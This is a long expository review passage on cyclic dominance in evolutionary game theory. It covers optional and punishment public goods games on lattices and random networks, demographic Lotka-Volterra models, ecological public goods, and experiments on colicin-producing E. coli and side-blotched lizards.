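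These thresholds depend on more than the payoffs. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, also used groups of five on a square lattice, but with σ = 0.8 and players who copy only neighbours with a higher score. Loners disappeared at r = 2.7 instead of 4.60. In groups of nine, the smallest r at which cooperators survive fell from about 3.27 to 2.03 when players could opt out.

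Finite lattices can give misleading results close to r = 2, where defectors become rare. If chance eliminates them, cooperators displace the loners and take over completely. A small lattice can therefore end in full cooperation at a value of r for which all three strategies survive on a large one.

Szabó and Hauert found that the share of defectors falls in proportion to r − 2 as r approaches the threshold at 2, while the strength of its fluctuations stays the same. On a lattice with L sites on each side, the average number of defectors is therefore proportional to (r − 2)L². Its random variation should be proportional to L if distant regions are independent. If r − 2 is halved, L must double to keep the same safety margin against defectors dying out by chance.

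Even on a large lattice, a strategy can die out shortly after a random start, before the waves have formed. Szabó and Hauert therefore lowered r gradually from a value at which the strategies reliably coexisted, or started with strips of defectors and loners in an area of cooperators. Hauert and Szabó started with fewer defectors than cooperators or loners to offset the advantage defectors have in a random mixture.

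### The same game on random networks

As in rock-paper-scissors, random links can synchronise distant regions. In a version of the game with eight neighbours per player, groups of five and σ = 1, Hauert gives the outcomes for a lattice and EvoLudo those for a random network:

| Factor r | Lattice | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Loners | Loners |
| 2 to 2.2 | All three | All three, with global oscillations |
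| 2.2 to 3.01 | All three | Defectors |
| 3.01 to 3.6 | Cooperators and defectors | Defectors |
| 3.6 to 3.68 | Cooperators and defectors | Cooperators and defectors |
| 3.68 to 4.6 | Cooperators | Cooperators and defectors |
| Above 4.6 | Cooperators | Cooperators |

At r = 2.1, loners dominate the random network most of the time, interrupted by a short burst of cooperation and an even shorter one of defection. Above r = 2.2, the swings grow until one strategy is lost, usually the loners. Without loners, defectors soon eliminate the cooperators.

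The two-player version shows the network's influence even more clearly. In Szabó and Hauert's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and loners and anyone paired with them earn 0.3. In a well-mixed population, this game always ends with loners only. With b = 1.5 and four neighbours per player, the strategies' shares became constant on a square lattice of 600 × 600 players but followed a limit cycle on a random network of 500,000.

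On the random network, the limit cycle began at b = 1.485. Above about 1.82, the oscillations grew until a strategy disappeared. Near this upper limit, at b = 1.8, coexistence did not last even with a million players; 87% of runs ended with loners and 13% with defectors.

The pair approximation predicts a limit cycle between b = 1.467 and about 1.85, close to the simulated range for the random network. It makes the same prediction for the lattice because it accounts for how many neighbours a player has, but not how those neighbours are connected.

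### Paid punishers

Punishment can create a loop in a public goods game that nobody may leave. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2021), in *Mercenary punishment in structured populations*, study punishers who do not contribute to the pool but receive a share of it. They fine the defectors in their group and bear a cost for doing so. With r = 3, groups of five, a fine of 0.4 and a punishment cost of 0.5, the payoffs from one group are:

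- Cooperator: 0.6c − 0.4
- Defector: 0.6c − 0.4p
- Punisher: 0.6c − 0.5

Here c and p are the numbers of cooperators and punishers among the other four players. With the same co-players, a cooperator always earns 0.1 more than a punisher. A punisher earns more than a defector if at least two of the others are punishers. A defector earns more than a cooperator if there are no punishers. On the lattice, players add up their earnings from five overlapping groups and neighbours have different co-players, but cooperators still beat punishers, punishers beat defectors, and defectors beat cooperators.

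In a well-mixed population, these rules lead to defection. Isolated punishers lose more than the defectors they fine, so they cannot spread when rare. Neighbouring punishers on a lattice support each other, much as tit-for-tat players do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

With a fine of 0.4, the strategies that survive on the lattice change as the cost of punishing rises. At first only punishers survive, then punishers and cooperators, then punishers, cooperators and defectors, and finally only defectors. At a cost of 0.5, all three strategies coexist in rotating spirals on a 400 × 400 lattice.

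### How a small lattice gives the wrong answer

Lee and colleagues ran simulations on lattices with 200 to 800 players on each side. On a large lattice, the three strategies' shares hold steady until the cost is close to the threshold at which coexistence gives way to defection. On a small lattice, the spirals are almost as wide as the lattice itself, so the strategies' shares of the whole population oscillate. These oscillations grow as the cost rises, until one strategy disappears.

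The final state then depends on which strategy dies out first. If cooperators do, punishers displace the defectors and take over, so it seems that a higher cost of punishment helps punishers win, even though it has weakened them. If punishers die out first, defectors win, as they would on a large lattice at a somewhat higher cost, and the modeller would underestimate the cost at which defectors start to win.

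These outcomes are errors only if the question is about a large population. A real community of 40,000 players on a 200 × 200 lattice could lose a strategy in the same way. The result depends on the size of the lattice as well as the payoffs, so attributing it to the payoffs alone is a mistake.

The most direct check is to repeat the simulation on larger lattices. If distant regions are independent, the relative swings on an 800 × 800 lattice should be about a quarter of those on a 200 × 200 one. If the swings stay the same size, that suggests a global oscillation like those on random networks. The set of surviving strategies should also stop changing as the lattice grows, though this takes larger lattices closer to a threshold.

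Lee and colleagues also use a test that works on lattices of moderate size. They let possible final states compete directly instead of waiting for each to arise by chance:

1. Divide the lattice into two halves, and fill one with punishers and cooperators and the other with defectors.
2. Prevent players from copying anyone across the border until the first half has reached a steady mixture.
3. Open the border and observe which state spreads.

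They applied this test to a version in which everyone pays the punishers a tax of 0.2 per group. Near one threshold, runs from random starts gave conflicting results even with identical parameters. The test used a 400 × 400 lattice and a fine of 0.2, and the border stayed closed for 20,000 steps. After it opened, the mixture of punishers and cooperators took over the lattice at a punishment cost of 0.87. At a cost of 0.88, defectors replaced the cooperators and coexisted with the punishers.

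The tax also removes the three-strategy cycle. A lone punisher collects 0.2 from each of the five group members, including itself, for a total of 1. This exceeds a punishment cost of 0.88, so punishers can spread among defectors even when rare. Cooperators pay the tax as well, so a small fine can leave punishers and defectors coexisting without cooperators.

### When people withhold punishment

In Topaz's model, the third strategy is to spare offenders and penalise those who confront them. Defenders of democratic institutions beat disruptors in a direct contest. Non-punishers beat defenders because they give up no payoff for defence, and disruptors spread among non-punishers because nobody stops them. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one in the voluntary game, where cooperators can displace loners.

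In the long run, the voluntary game has neutral cycles, while Topaz's rate equations lead to an attracting heteroclinic cycle if the product of the three losses exceeds the product of the three wins.

When Topaz simulated such payoffs in finite populations without random adoption, non-punishers disappeared first in 74% of runs with 1,000 individuals and 89% with 100,000. When nearly everyone is a disruptor, non-punishers decline at a rate of 3 while defenders grow at a rate of 0.5. By the time defenders have multiplied by 2.7, the number of non-punishers has fallen by a factor of about 400. Defenders then usually displace the disruptors, so most of these finite populations end with defenders alone, whereas the infinite population repeatedly returns to disruption.

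The loop disappears if non-punishers can also spread among disruptors, for example because they gain something from accommodating them. Let b be the defenders' advantage when rare among disruptors, d their disadvantage when rare among non-punishers, and c the disruptors' advantage when rare among non-punishers. Defenders die out if the non-punishers' advantage when rare among disruptors is at least

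bc/(c + d)

If b, c and d all equal 1, the threshold is 0.5, so defenders can disappear even though their advantage over disruptors is twice the threshold. Below the threshold, the rate equations lead to a steady mixture of all three strategies.

Both versions assume that defending lowers a player's payoff even when there are no disruptors to confront, and that the same people tolerate disruption and penalise its opponents. Topaz cites evidence for each attitude but acknowledges that no study has directly tested whether they go together. A disruptive government's fall and later return would also not be enough to identify a heteroclinic cycle, because if people occasionally adopt strategies at random, a finite population will eventually return to disruption whatever the payoffs.

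## Cooperators and defectors when population size varies

The cycles in public goods games needed a third strategy, such as staying out or punishing. Cooperators and defectors alone cannot cycle in a well-mixed population of constant size, but they may if its size varies, depending on how payoffs affect births and deaths.

### Payoffs that act on deaths

*Stochastic game dynamics under demographic fluctuations* (Huang, Hauert and Traulsen, 2015) models competition in which payoffs determine who survives. Individuals of two types, X and Y, reproduce at a constant rate and sometimes die from causes other than competition. They also meet at random, and a meeting may kill one of the two. If X earns b against Y, such a meeting kills the X at rate 1/(bM), so a higher payoff means a lower risk of death. Here M scales the population size and does not stand for mobility.

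Let X earn a against its own type and b against Y, and let Y earn c against X and d against its own type. Let r be the birth rate minus the rate of spontaneous death, which is the same for both types. The number of meetings between two types is proportional to the product of their numbers, x and y. Adding up births and deaths for a large population gives

dx/dt = x(r − x/(aM) − y/(bM))

dy/dt = y(r − x/(cM) − y/(dM))

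These are competitive Lotka-Volterra equations, in which each type slows the growth of both. Every competition coefficient is the inverse of a payoff, divided by M. A game leads directly to Lotka-Volterra equations if payoffs set the rates of events between two individuals, because the growth rate per individual is then a constant plus a term proportional to the number of each type. Unlike Hofbauer's equivalence, this derivation gives one equation per strategy and describes the actual numbers of individuals.

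Huang and colleagues use the snowdrift game as their example. Two players face a task worth 1.5 to each. Doing the work alone reduces a player's payoff by 1, and the players share that reduction if both cooperate. If both defect, each earns 0.05.

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defector earns | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Cooperator's competition coefficient, times M | 1 | 2 |
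| Defector's competition coefficient, times M | 0.67 | 20 |

With M = 2,000 and r = 0.5, the steady state has 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, so 98% of the population cooperates. The ordinary replicator equation gives 47% for the same payoffs. The results differ because the share of cooperators here follows a replicator equation in which −1/a, −1/b, −1/c and −1/d replace the payoffs. This keeps the order of the payoffs, so the same type gains when rare, but it makes the payoff extremely low when two defectors meet.

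Huang and colleagues show that if payoffs acted on births, which might seem more natural, the shares of the types would follow the ordinary replicator equation, at a speed proportional to the total population. But a population of one type would either die out or grow without limit, depending on its starting size, because every birth would require two parents to meet.

### Extinction of the whole population

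In the finite version of the model, both types can die out by chance. Usually the rarer type disappears first, and the other then fluctuates around the level it can sustain alone until it dies out too. The expected time to extinction grows rapidly with M.

For this to be possible, the model must include spontaneous deaths separately from births. The rate equations contain only the difference r, but if all deaths came from competition, the last individual could never die. The separate rates also determine how likely a small population is to die out. Without competition, the descendants of a single founder die out with a probability equal to the death rate divided by the birth rate. For a birth rate of 0.6, that is 83% if the death rate is 0.5 and 17% if it is 0.1.

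In the snowdrift example, the 18 defectors are much more likely to disappear by chance than the 964 cooperators. If the defectors disappear, the population returns to about 1,000 cooperators. If the cooperators disappeared instead, about 50 defectors would remain, and they would be at much greater risk of dying out. In a model with constant population size, both populations would be equally secure.

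### Why two competitors cannot oscillate

If both types have the same r, their shares follow a replicator equation and therefore cannot cycle. The total population settles once the shares do.

When the growth rates differ, the argument depends on how the two types affect each other. If X becomes more common than in the steady state, it reduces Y. Fewer Ys mean less competition for X, which reinforces the original increase. A cycle requires a response that eventually reverses the change.

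Near a steady state, let A and B be the effects of X and Y on their own growth, and let C be the product of their effects on each other. Small disturbances grow or shrink at the rates

(A + B)/2 ± √((A − B)²/4 + C)

In a competitive system, both cross-effects are negative, so their product C is positive, the square root is real and there is no oscillation. In a predator-prey system, predators reduce prey and prey increase predators, so C is negative. The populations oscillate if C is below −(A − B)²/4. In the classical predator-prey equations, A and B are zero, so the cycles are neutral.

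In a predator equation, prey must also increase predator growth. In Huang and colleagues' model, this would require a negative rate of competitive death. Meetings cannot occur at a negative rate, so no choice of payoffs gives a predator-prey cycle.

The result also holds far from the steady state. *Systems of Differential Equations That Are Competitive or Cooperative II* proves that if two variables each promote the other's growth, both eventually change in only one direction. The theorem also applies to two competitors, because reversing the sign of one variable turns them into such a pair.

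Demographic noise does not create a quasi-cycle either. Each birth or death in the model changes the number of only one type, so the two noise terms are independent. The power spectrum near a stable mixture therefore falls steadily as frequency increases from zero, without the peak that a quasi-cycle would produce.

In another example from Huang and colleagues, three competing types oscillate. Each type earns 0.5 against itself, 0.7 against the type it beats and 0.4 against the type that beats it. With M = 10,000 and r = 0.5, the steady state has about 843 individuals of each type. Linearising the equations gives damped oscillations with a period of about 80 time units, each cycle about four fifths as large as the one before, but the simulated population kept oscillating. The method of McKane and Newman predicts a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean for each type. With swings this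 large, a much smaller population would soon lose a type.

### A constant-size process with Lotka-Volterra equilibria

A population of constant size can also have the same steady state as Lotka-Volterra equations for varying numbers. Noble, Hastings and Fagan (2011), in *Multivariate Moran Process with Lotka-Volterra Phenomenology*, constructed such a process for any number of types. In each step, a randomly chosen individual dies and a new one takes its place. The chance that the newcomer belongs to type i is proportional to the number of that type, nᵢ, times the weight

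wᵢ = exp(rᵢ − Σₖ aᵢₖnₖ/N)

Here N is the fixed number of individuals. The growth rates rᵢ and competition coefficients aᵢₖ come from the Lotka-Volterra equations, rescaled so that the steady-state densities add up to one. At the steady state every exponent is zero, so all types have the same weight and none has an advantage.

Noble and colleagues also prove that if the matrix with entries aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ is positive definite, the Lotka-Volterra steady state attracts every population that contains all types. For two equally strong competitors, this condition means that each type limits itself more than it limits the other. Under the same condition, the corresponding state of the constant-size process attracts at least nearby populations in the limit of large N.

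For 100 individuals of two types, they calculated the quasi-stationary distribution, which is the distribution among populations that have not yet lost a type. It peaked at equal numbers when competition within types was stronger (0.52 against 0.48), and at the extremes when competition between types was stronger.

The match holds only if the population is large or the types differ weakly. In small populations with strong differences, a type that the Lotka-Volterra equations exclude can take over more often than a neutral newcomer would, because even one individual of that type noticeably harms its competitor.

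The correspondence has been proved for steady states and their stability. It cannot extend to cycles in general, because the rate equation for two types in a population of constant size cannot reproduce a predator-prey cycle. The stability result does not apply to the classical predator-prey equations, because their matrix has zeros on its diagonal and so is not positive definite.

With three types, cycles can occur in both the fixed-size and variable-size models in special cases. If competition is symmetric, as in Huang and colleagues' example, linearising both models gives the same spiral around the steady state, apart from the unit of time. Small oscillations in that example barely change the total population, so fixing it makes little difference.

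*A mapping of the stochastic Lotka-Volterra model to models of population genetics* (2017) gives a more general condition for replacing a competition model in which population size varies with one in which it is constant. The population's total size must settle much faster than its composition. The three-type example meets this condition, because a disturbance of the total size shrinks by a factor of e in two time units, while a cycle takes about 80.

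### How defectors thin the population

Cooperators and defectors can cycle if population density changes the game. *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006) introduced a public goods game with this property. Each player tries to fill a group of G places from the population, but some places stay empty when the population is sparse. Contributions and the factor r by which the pool grows work as before, but payoffs now affect the birth rate.

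If r is between 2 and G, small groups favour cooperators and large groups favour defectors, as in the game with loners. Defectors therefore spread in a dense population, which shrinks the pools until births fall below deaths. The population then thins until most groups are small enough for cooperators to do better, and their contributions raise the birth rate again.

Let x and y be the densities of cooperators and defectors, and let z = 1 − x − y be the share of vacant space. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, analyse the equations

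dx/dt = x(z(P_C + β) − δ)

dy/dt = y(z(P_D + β) − δ)

P_C and P_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, β is a basic birth rate and δ is the death rate. Births need vacant space, so they are proportional to z. Defectors out-earn cooperators by F(z), the same function as in the public goods game with loners, because vacant places reduce group size just as loners do. With f for the fraction of cooperators, the equations become

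df/dt = −z f(1 − f)F(z)

dz/dt = (1 − z)(δ − z(β + f(r − 1)(1 − z^(G−1))))

Vacant space favours cooperators, but cooperators reduce vacant space, so the two effects have opposite signs, as in a predator-prey cycle. In terms of the numbers of each type, defectors resemble predators because, near the steady state at the densities where cycles arise, more cooperators help both types grow and more defectors hinder both. If δ is greater than β, defectors also die out without cooperators, as predators do without prey.

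The pairwise Lotka-Volterra form no longer applies, because payoffs depend on the whole distribution of group sizes. As in the game with loners, a cycle requires groups of more than two.

### The condition for oscillation

In the game with loners, the population followed neutral cycles. Here density also affects its own growth, so a small oscillation around the steady state normally shrinks or grows. If ẑ is the vacant share at the steady state, Hauert and colleagues' analysis implies that disturbances grow when

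δ(Gẑ^(G−1) − 1) > β(G − 1)ẑ^G

For β = 0, the birth rate per head at a given fraction of cooperators is proportional to z(1 − z^(G−1)), the vacant space times the chance of finding at least one other player. In a sparse enough population, further losses lower this birth rate because the shortage of partners outweighs the additional space, and the lower birth rate leads to more losses. Ecologists call such a decline in growth at low density an Allee effect.

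The product is highest at z = G^(−1/(G−1)). If the steady state lies exactly there, the factor r is

r_H = G(G^(1/(G−1)) − 1)

The steady state is stable when r exceeds a threshold, which is 2.48 for groups of five and 2.77 for groups of eight. A larger r stabilizes it by making the population denser. In groups of eight, the population must fill at least 26% of the space for disturbances to shrink.

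With a basic birth rate, the threshold changes. Hauert and colleagues give this sequence for G = 8, β = 1 and δ = 1.2:

| Factor r | Near the mixed steady state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.08 | No such state | Extinction |
| 2.08 to 2.17 | Disturbances grow without oscillating | Extinction |
| 2.17 to 2.37 | Oscillations grow | Extinction |
| 2.37 to 3.52 | Oscillations shrink | Coexistence or extinction |
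| 3.52 to 6.53 | Disturbances shrink without oscillating | Coexistence or extinction |
| Above 6.53 | No such state | Cooperators only, or extinction |

Where the table lists two outcomes, the population dies out if it starts too sparse or with too many defectors. If β is greater than δ, defectors can survive alone, and the mixed steady state is stable whenever it exists.

A cycle can last only if something stops the oscillation from growing until the population goes extinct. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli did not find a lasting cycle at first, but in a correction to their paper they reported a limit cycle for groups of eight with β = 0 and δ = 0.5, at r = 2.76, just below the threshold of 2.7672. As r decreases further, the cycle quickly grows and disappears, and the population dies out.

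Two strategies can have a limit cycle, but only under narrow conditions. Hauert and colleagues later showed that for β = 0, a stable limit cycle appears just below the threshold in groups of up to eight. In larger groups, a limit cycle can exist alongside a stable steady state, so the starting point determines whether the oscillation lasts. However, β = 0 can make the cooperators' birth rate negative. If β is just large enough to prevent this, stable cycles near the threshold occur only in groups of fewer than seven, and for β = 1 they do not occur.

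These equations describe an infinite population. In a finite one, demographic noise should also sustain quasi-cycles where the equations predict slowly shrinking oscillations, which occur over a wider range of parameters than limit cycles do. But when δ is greater than β, extinction is always a second possible outcome, so a large swing could end the population instead of starting another cycle.

### Which spatial patterns prevent extinction

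Wakano, Nowak and Hauert (2009), in *Spatial dynamics of ecological public goods*, added random movement in two dimensions to the equations. They used the same values as in the table (G = 8, β = 1 and δ = 1.2). With these values, a well-mixed population dies out if r is below 2.366, but movement can prevent extinction, especially if defectors move faster than cooperators.

A small cluster of cooperators raises the local birth rate of both types. Fast-moving defectors do limited damage inside the cluster because they soon leave it, and they then suppress cooperators around it. Further away, where defectors are rare again, another cluster can form. The resulting arrangement of clusters is a Turing pattern, which arises when a process that reinforces itself spreads more slowly than the process that inhibits it.

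The following results come from Wakano and colleagues and from Wakano and Hauert (2011), in *Pattern formation and chaos in spatial ecological public goods games*:

| Factor r | Defectors' diffusion rate relative to cooperators' | Without space | With space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 10 | Extinction | Static spots and stripes |
| 2.34 | 2 | Extinction | Irregular, changing patterns |
| 2.34 | 4 | Extinction | Quiet periods and sudden bursts |
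| 2.34 | 100 | Extinction | Static pattern |
| 2.5 | 2 | Coexistence possible | Uniform mixture |
| 2.5 | 100 | Coexistence possible | Static pattern |

Static spots and stripes prevent extinction by ending the oscillation, but the irregular patterns preserve local cycles. At r = 2.34 and a diffusion ratio of 4, Wakano and Hauert measured a local period of 52.5 time units, compared with 46.5 for small oscillations in the non-spatial equations. The local swings grow until both types almost disappear from an area. Cooperators arriving from nearby then start a new round of growth, and defectors follow.

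As in the lattice models, average densities across the whole area oscillate much less than local densities. When Wakano and Hauert started from a symmetrical arrangement, the regions first oscillated together and nearly died out, leaving only a few small patches. The population recovered from these patches, and its regions later stopped oscillating in sync.

They classify the irregular patterns as chaos because tiny differences between two populations grew exponentially. But they could not rule out that the patterns end in extinction after a very long time.

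Wakano and colleagues found changing patterns just below the threshold even when cooperators and defectors moved at the same rate. When cooperators moved faster, space made little difference outside a small range near the threshold. Wakano and colleagues justify faster defectors by arguing that defectors exhaust the local resource and have to move on, but they assume this difference in speed rather than deriving it from the model.

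The spatial model has no demographic noise, and its densities can become extremely small without reaching zero. In a population of whole individuals, an almost empty area could lose both types, and only migrants could then repopulate it. The simulated squares were also large, at 256 to 400 units wide, compared with about 25 units between clusters for r = 2.34 and a diffusion ratio of 5. A territory with room for only one or two clusters would have fewer sources of migrants, and a synchronised decline could more easily eliminate the whole population.

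## Bacteria, lizards and laboratory predators

Researchers studying living populations have to infer the payoffs and how much the population mixes, often from a record of only one or two cycles, whereas a modeller chooses both. Bacteria are the best test of the effect of space because an experimenter can mix them at will.

### A loop of three bacterial strains

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* produce colicins, toxins that kill related bacteria. A producer carries genes for the toxin, for a protein that protects the cell from it, and for a protein that bursts the cell to release it. Only a small fraction of producers burst. The toxin kills sensitive cells, but some have mutations that make them resistant, usually by altering a surface protein through which the toxin enters. That protein also helps the cell absorb nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive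 ones.

Producers kill sensitive cells, and sensitive cells outgrow resistant cells, so the three strains form a loop if resistant cells still outgrow producers.

Claussen and Traulsen take their bacterial example from a 2002 experiment by Kerr and colleagues, who first tested the strains in pairs. Over 24 hours, resistant cells went through 1.9 times as many doublings as producers. They went through 59% as many doublings as sensitive cells in liquid, and 73% as many on plates.

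The experimenters also simulated the loop on a lattice of 250 × 250 sites. All strains have the same chance of filling an empty neighbouring site, so they differ only in how likely they are to die when the simulation picks them. In the main example, the probability of death is 1/3 for producers and 10/32 for resistant cells. For sensitive cells it is 1/4 plus 3/4 times the fraction of neighbouring sites occupied by producers.

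In a well-mixed population, producers therefore have an advantage over sensitive cells only if they occupy more than a ninth of all sites. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, explains that rare producers are at a disadvantage because they bear the burden of making the toxin, while non-producers share the benefit of the killing. On a lattice with eight neighbours per site, one neighbouring producer is enough to raise a sensitive cell's probability of dying to 0.344, just above the producer's own.

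The mixed version has no steady state with all three strains, because resistant cells always die less often than producers and so keep increasing relative to them. A larger mixed population would therefore not preserve all three strains. In simulations with local interaction, all three survived for at least 10,000 time units over a substantial range of rates, but in the mixed simulations they never coexisted in that range.

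### Flasks and plates

Kerr and colleagues then grew the three strains together in three environments, with three replicates of each. Every 24 hours, they transferred a sample to fresh medium:

| Environment | How the sample moved | Strains left after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Shaken flask | A small volume of the mixed liquid | Resistant only |
| Undisturbed plate | One imprint on velvet, which kept the spatial pattern | All three |
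| Mixed plate | Four imprints on the same velvet, each at a different angle | Resistant only |

A week of daily transfers amounted to about 66 generations. In the flasks, sensitive cells fell below the detection limit within about a day and producers within about five days.

This is strong evidence that spatial structure protects coexistence. The strains were the same in every environment, and the experimenters matched the number of cells they transferred. The mixed plate also rules out a simple difference between liquid and solid surfaces as the explanation. Other starting patterns and proportions gave similar results.

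The strains on the undisturbed plates came into contact, so isolation alone does not explain their survival. A single droplet of bacteria could cover nearly a whole plate in a week, and photographs showed resistant cells advancing into producers, and producers into sensitive cells. The advance of sensitive cells into resistant ones was not visible, because the two grow to similar densities. The experimenters inferred it because sensitive cells did not steadily decline.

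The experiment provides less evidence about cycles, because a week is too short to show that the fronts would keep moving. The experimenters stopped after a week because sensitive cells had produced many new resistant mutants. Such mutation could bring back a lost resistant strain, which could not happen in the simulation.

The mixed plate also doesn't test the critical mobility, because turning the velvet carries bacteria across the plate once a day, which resembles random long-range links more than gradual movement. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* proposes a closer test, in which bacteria swim in agar of varying softness. In the softest agar, one strain should take over the whole dish.

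Nutrient supply and flowing liquid can also change the game between such strains, according to *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*.

### The same loop in mice

The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* describes a 2004 study in which Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley looked for the rock-paper-scissors loop in living mice. They gave 72 mice an antibiotic that removed the animals' own *E. coli* and related bacteria, then gave each mouse one strain that could tolerate the drug. Each strain persisted on its own for more than four weeks.

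In each of two experiments, 12 cages each held three mice, one carrying toxin-producing bacteria, one carrying sensitive bacteria and one carrying resistant bacteria. The mice could mix freely and pass bacteria to one another. The toxin was colicin E1 in the first experiment and colicin E2 in the second. In the first experiment, Kirkup and Riley sampled droppings twice a week for 12 weeks.

Each mouse nearly always carried one dominant strain. With colicin E1, producers tended to replace sensitive cells, resistant cells replaced producers, and sensitive cells replaced resistant cells. The data supported each step at the 95% level. With colicin E2 there were fewer replacements (43, compared with 123 for E1), and sensitive cells disappeared too early to test whether they replaced resistant cells.

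Kirkup and Riley therefore waited until resistant cells dominated every mouse and then put a new mouse with sensitive bacteria into each cage. The sensitive strain took over in 11 of the 16 mice, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). *The Scientist* reported that some researchers remained unconvinced by the study.

The results support the order of the loop but not lasting coexistence. In the first experiment, producers had disappeared from all but two cages by week 7, and the cages ended with either sensitive or resistant cells. Diversity was lost more slowly across a whole cage than within one mouse, but it was still lost, although Szolnoki and colleagues cite the mice as evidence that migration between hosts is sufficient to preserve it.

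The small number of hosts probably explains the loss. Each mouse carried millions of the bacteria, but one strain usually dominated each mouse, so a cage behaved like a lattice with three sites. The plates, by comparison, started with 31 droplets. The number of separate patches can matter more to a strain's survival than the number of cells.

Strains sometimes reappeared in a cage after seeming to die out. Producers did so 14 times, and mutation is very unlikely to have recreated them. Kirkup and Riley suspected that small numbers had survived undetected, since their method could miss a strain that made up less than 1% of the bacteria. An apparent extinction in such data can therefore mean only that the strain became too rare to detect.

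### Engineered strains and the advantage of weakness

Natural producers, sensitive cells and resistant cells compete in different ways, so it is hard to say which strain is the weakest. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, three engineered *E. coli* strains all compete by poisoning. Each carries one toxin, immunity to its own toxin, and immunity to the toxin of the strain it is meant to beat:

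| Strain | Toxin | How the toxin kills | Strain it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Colicin E3 | Stops protein production | Green |
| Green | Colicin E7 | Breaks down DNA | Blue |
| Blue | Colicin V | Disrupts the cell membrane | Red |

The toxins are not equally effective. According to the press release *When strains of E.coli play rock-paper-scissors* (2020), the strongest strain was not the one that survived. This fits the "survival of the weakest" that theory predicts for loops of three strategies, but it does not show what kind of cycle occurs before the other strains die out.

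In 2019, Liao and colleagues, who built these strains, used an earlier engineered loop to replace one bacterial population with the next. The succession was not a self-sustaining cycle, because they added each new strain themselves.

Evolution can also favour weaker competitors. *Bacteria develop restraint for survival in a rock-paper-scissors community* (2011) describes research at the University of Washington in which bacteria in a spatially structured community evolved to compete less aggressively. In the colicin loop, a resistant strain that grows too fast eliminates the producers around it, leaving nothing to stop the sensitive cells from outgrowing it. Restraint helps a strain only if growing too fast harms that same strain, so it depends on local interaction.

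### Three kinds of male lizard

Hilbe (2025), in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*, uses Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively's well-known 1996 study of side-blotched lizards as an example. Males of this small North American species have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males defend smaller territories. Yellow males have no territory, look like females and mate in secret.

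Sinervo and Lively followed the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The record therefore contains about one full cycle of four years.

To test whether competition caused this sequence, they estimated how a male's neighbours affected his access to females. In 1993, each blue neighbour gave an orange male exclusive access to 1.1 additional females. In 1992, each orange neighbour gave a yellow male exclusive access to 0.23 more females and shared access to another 0.54. Each yellow neighbour gave a blue male shared access to 0.25 more females. These advantages match the direction of the changes in numbers, which makes the single cycle more convincing than the counts alone would.

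Similar cycles occur in the common lizard, which has orange, white and yellow males. The cycles last 3 to 4 years at low altitudes and 6 to 8 years at high altitudes.

### Coexistence through payoffs

Claussen and Traulsen conclude that the lizards' payoffs make the steady state attracting, so the three types could coexist without spatial separation. They calculate a critical population size of at least 20 from Sinervo and Lively's payoffs. The outcrop had between 62 and 127 males from 1991 to 1995, but coexistence becomes durable only in populations well above the critical size.

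For the bacteria, they conclude that the payoffs make the steady state repelling. They infer this from how quickly strains disappeared in mixed cultures, since nobody had measured a full payoff matrix. The simulation by Kerr and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that there is no mixed steady state. Both explanations imply that the bacteria need spatial structure to coexist.

*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) used a longer record of the lizards, with counts from the main site from 1990 to 2013 and from three nearby sites for 14 years. In 1999, the researchers stocked these three sites with young lizards from controlled crosses, making a different colour common at each.

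They fitted a replicator equation with yearly steps to the counts, estimating the payoffs that made the observed changes most likely. The estimates confirm the loop and also show that each type does worst against its own kind. A type therefore loses its advantage as soon as it becomes common, which makes the steady state strongly attracting. At that state, the population is about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. Under average conditions, it would settle there within 5 to 8 years, even from very unequal starting proportions.

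Yet the lizards kept oscillating, with a period of 4 to 5 years. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to changes in temperature and population density, which alter the payoffs and so shift the steady state before the population reaches it. In some years, the steady state for that year's conditions contains only two types.

This resembles a quasi-cycle because outside disturbances sustain a damped oscillation. But much of the disturbance comes from the environment rather than from the randomness of individual births and deaths. A hot summer affects all the lizards at a site, so its effect would not shrink as 1/√N in a larger population.

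The remaining random variation is also larger than expected from the number of males. The best-fitting model treats each generation as a random sample of about 34 breeding males. For a type with a 40% share, this gives a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points per generation, compared with 5 points for a sample of 100. Either few males breed successfully, or the model leaves out other influences.

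Weather also synchronises different sites. The three experimental populations began at different stages of the cycle but fell roughly into step with the main population within ten generations. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to the populations' shared temperature. If the types depended on out-of-step regions to survive, shared weather would put them at risk even if no lizard moved between sites.

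### Two inherited types instead of three

The models of the lizards assumed that all three male strategies are inherited. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two inherited variants, near a gene involved in making both pigments and brain chemicals. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of the orange variant, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue variant. Most yellow males were genetically like blue males.

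Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant becomes yellow if he cannot obtain a territory. In earlier field studies, some yellow males turned blue late in the season, usually when a territory became free. Fourteen years of counts also fit this explanation, because blue and yellow males tended to be common in the same years. If the three types were inherited separately, they would compete for shares of the population, and blue and yellow should not rise together.

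The finding weakens the payoff estimates of Friedman and colleagues, who counted yellow as a third inherited variant. If there are only two inherited variants, the share of one describes the inherited composition, and a single share cannot cycle under the continuous replicator equation. But most of these lizards live for only one breeding season, so selection acts in yearly steps and can overshoot the steady state.

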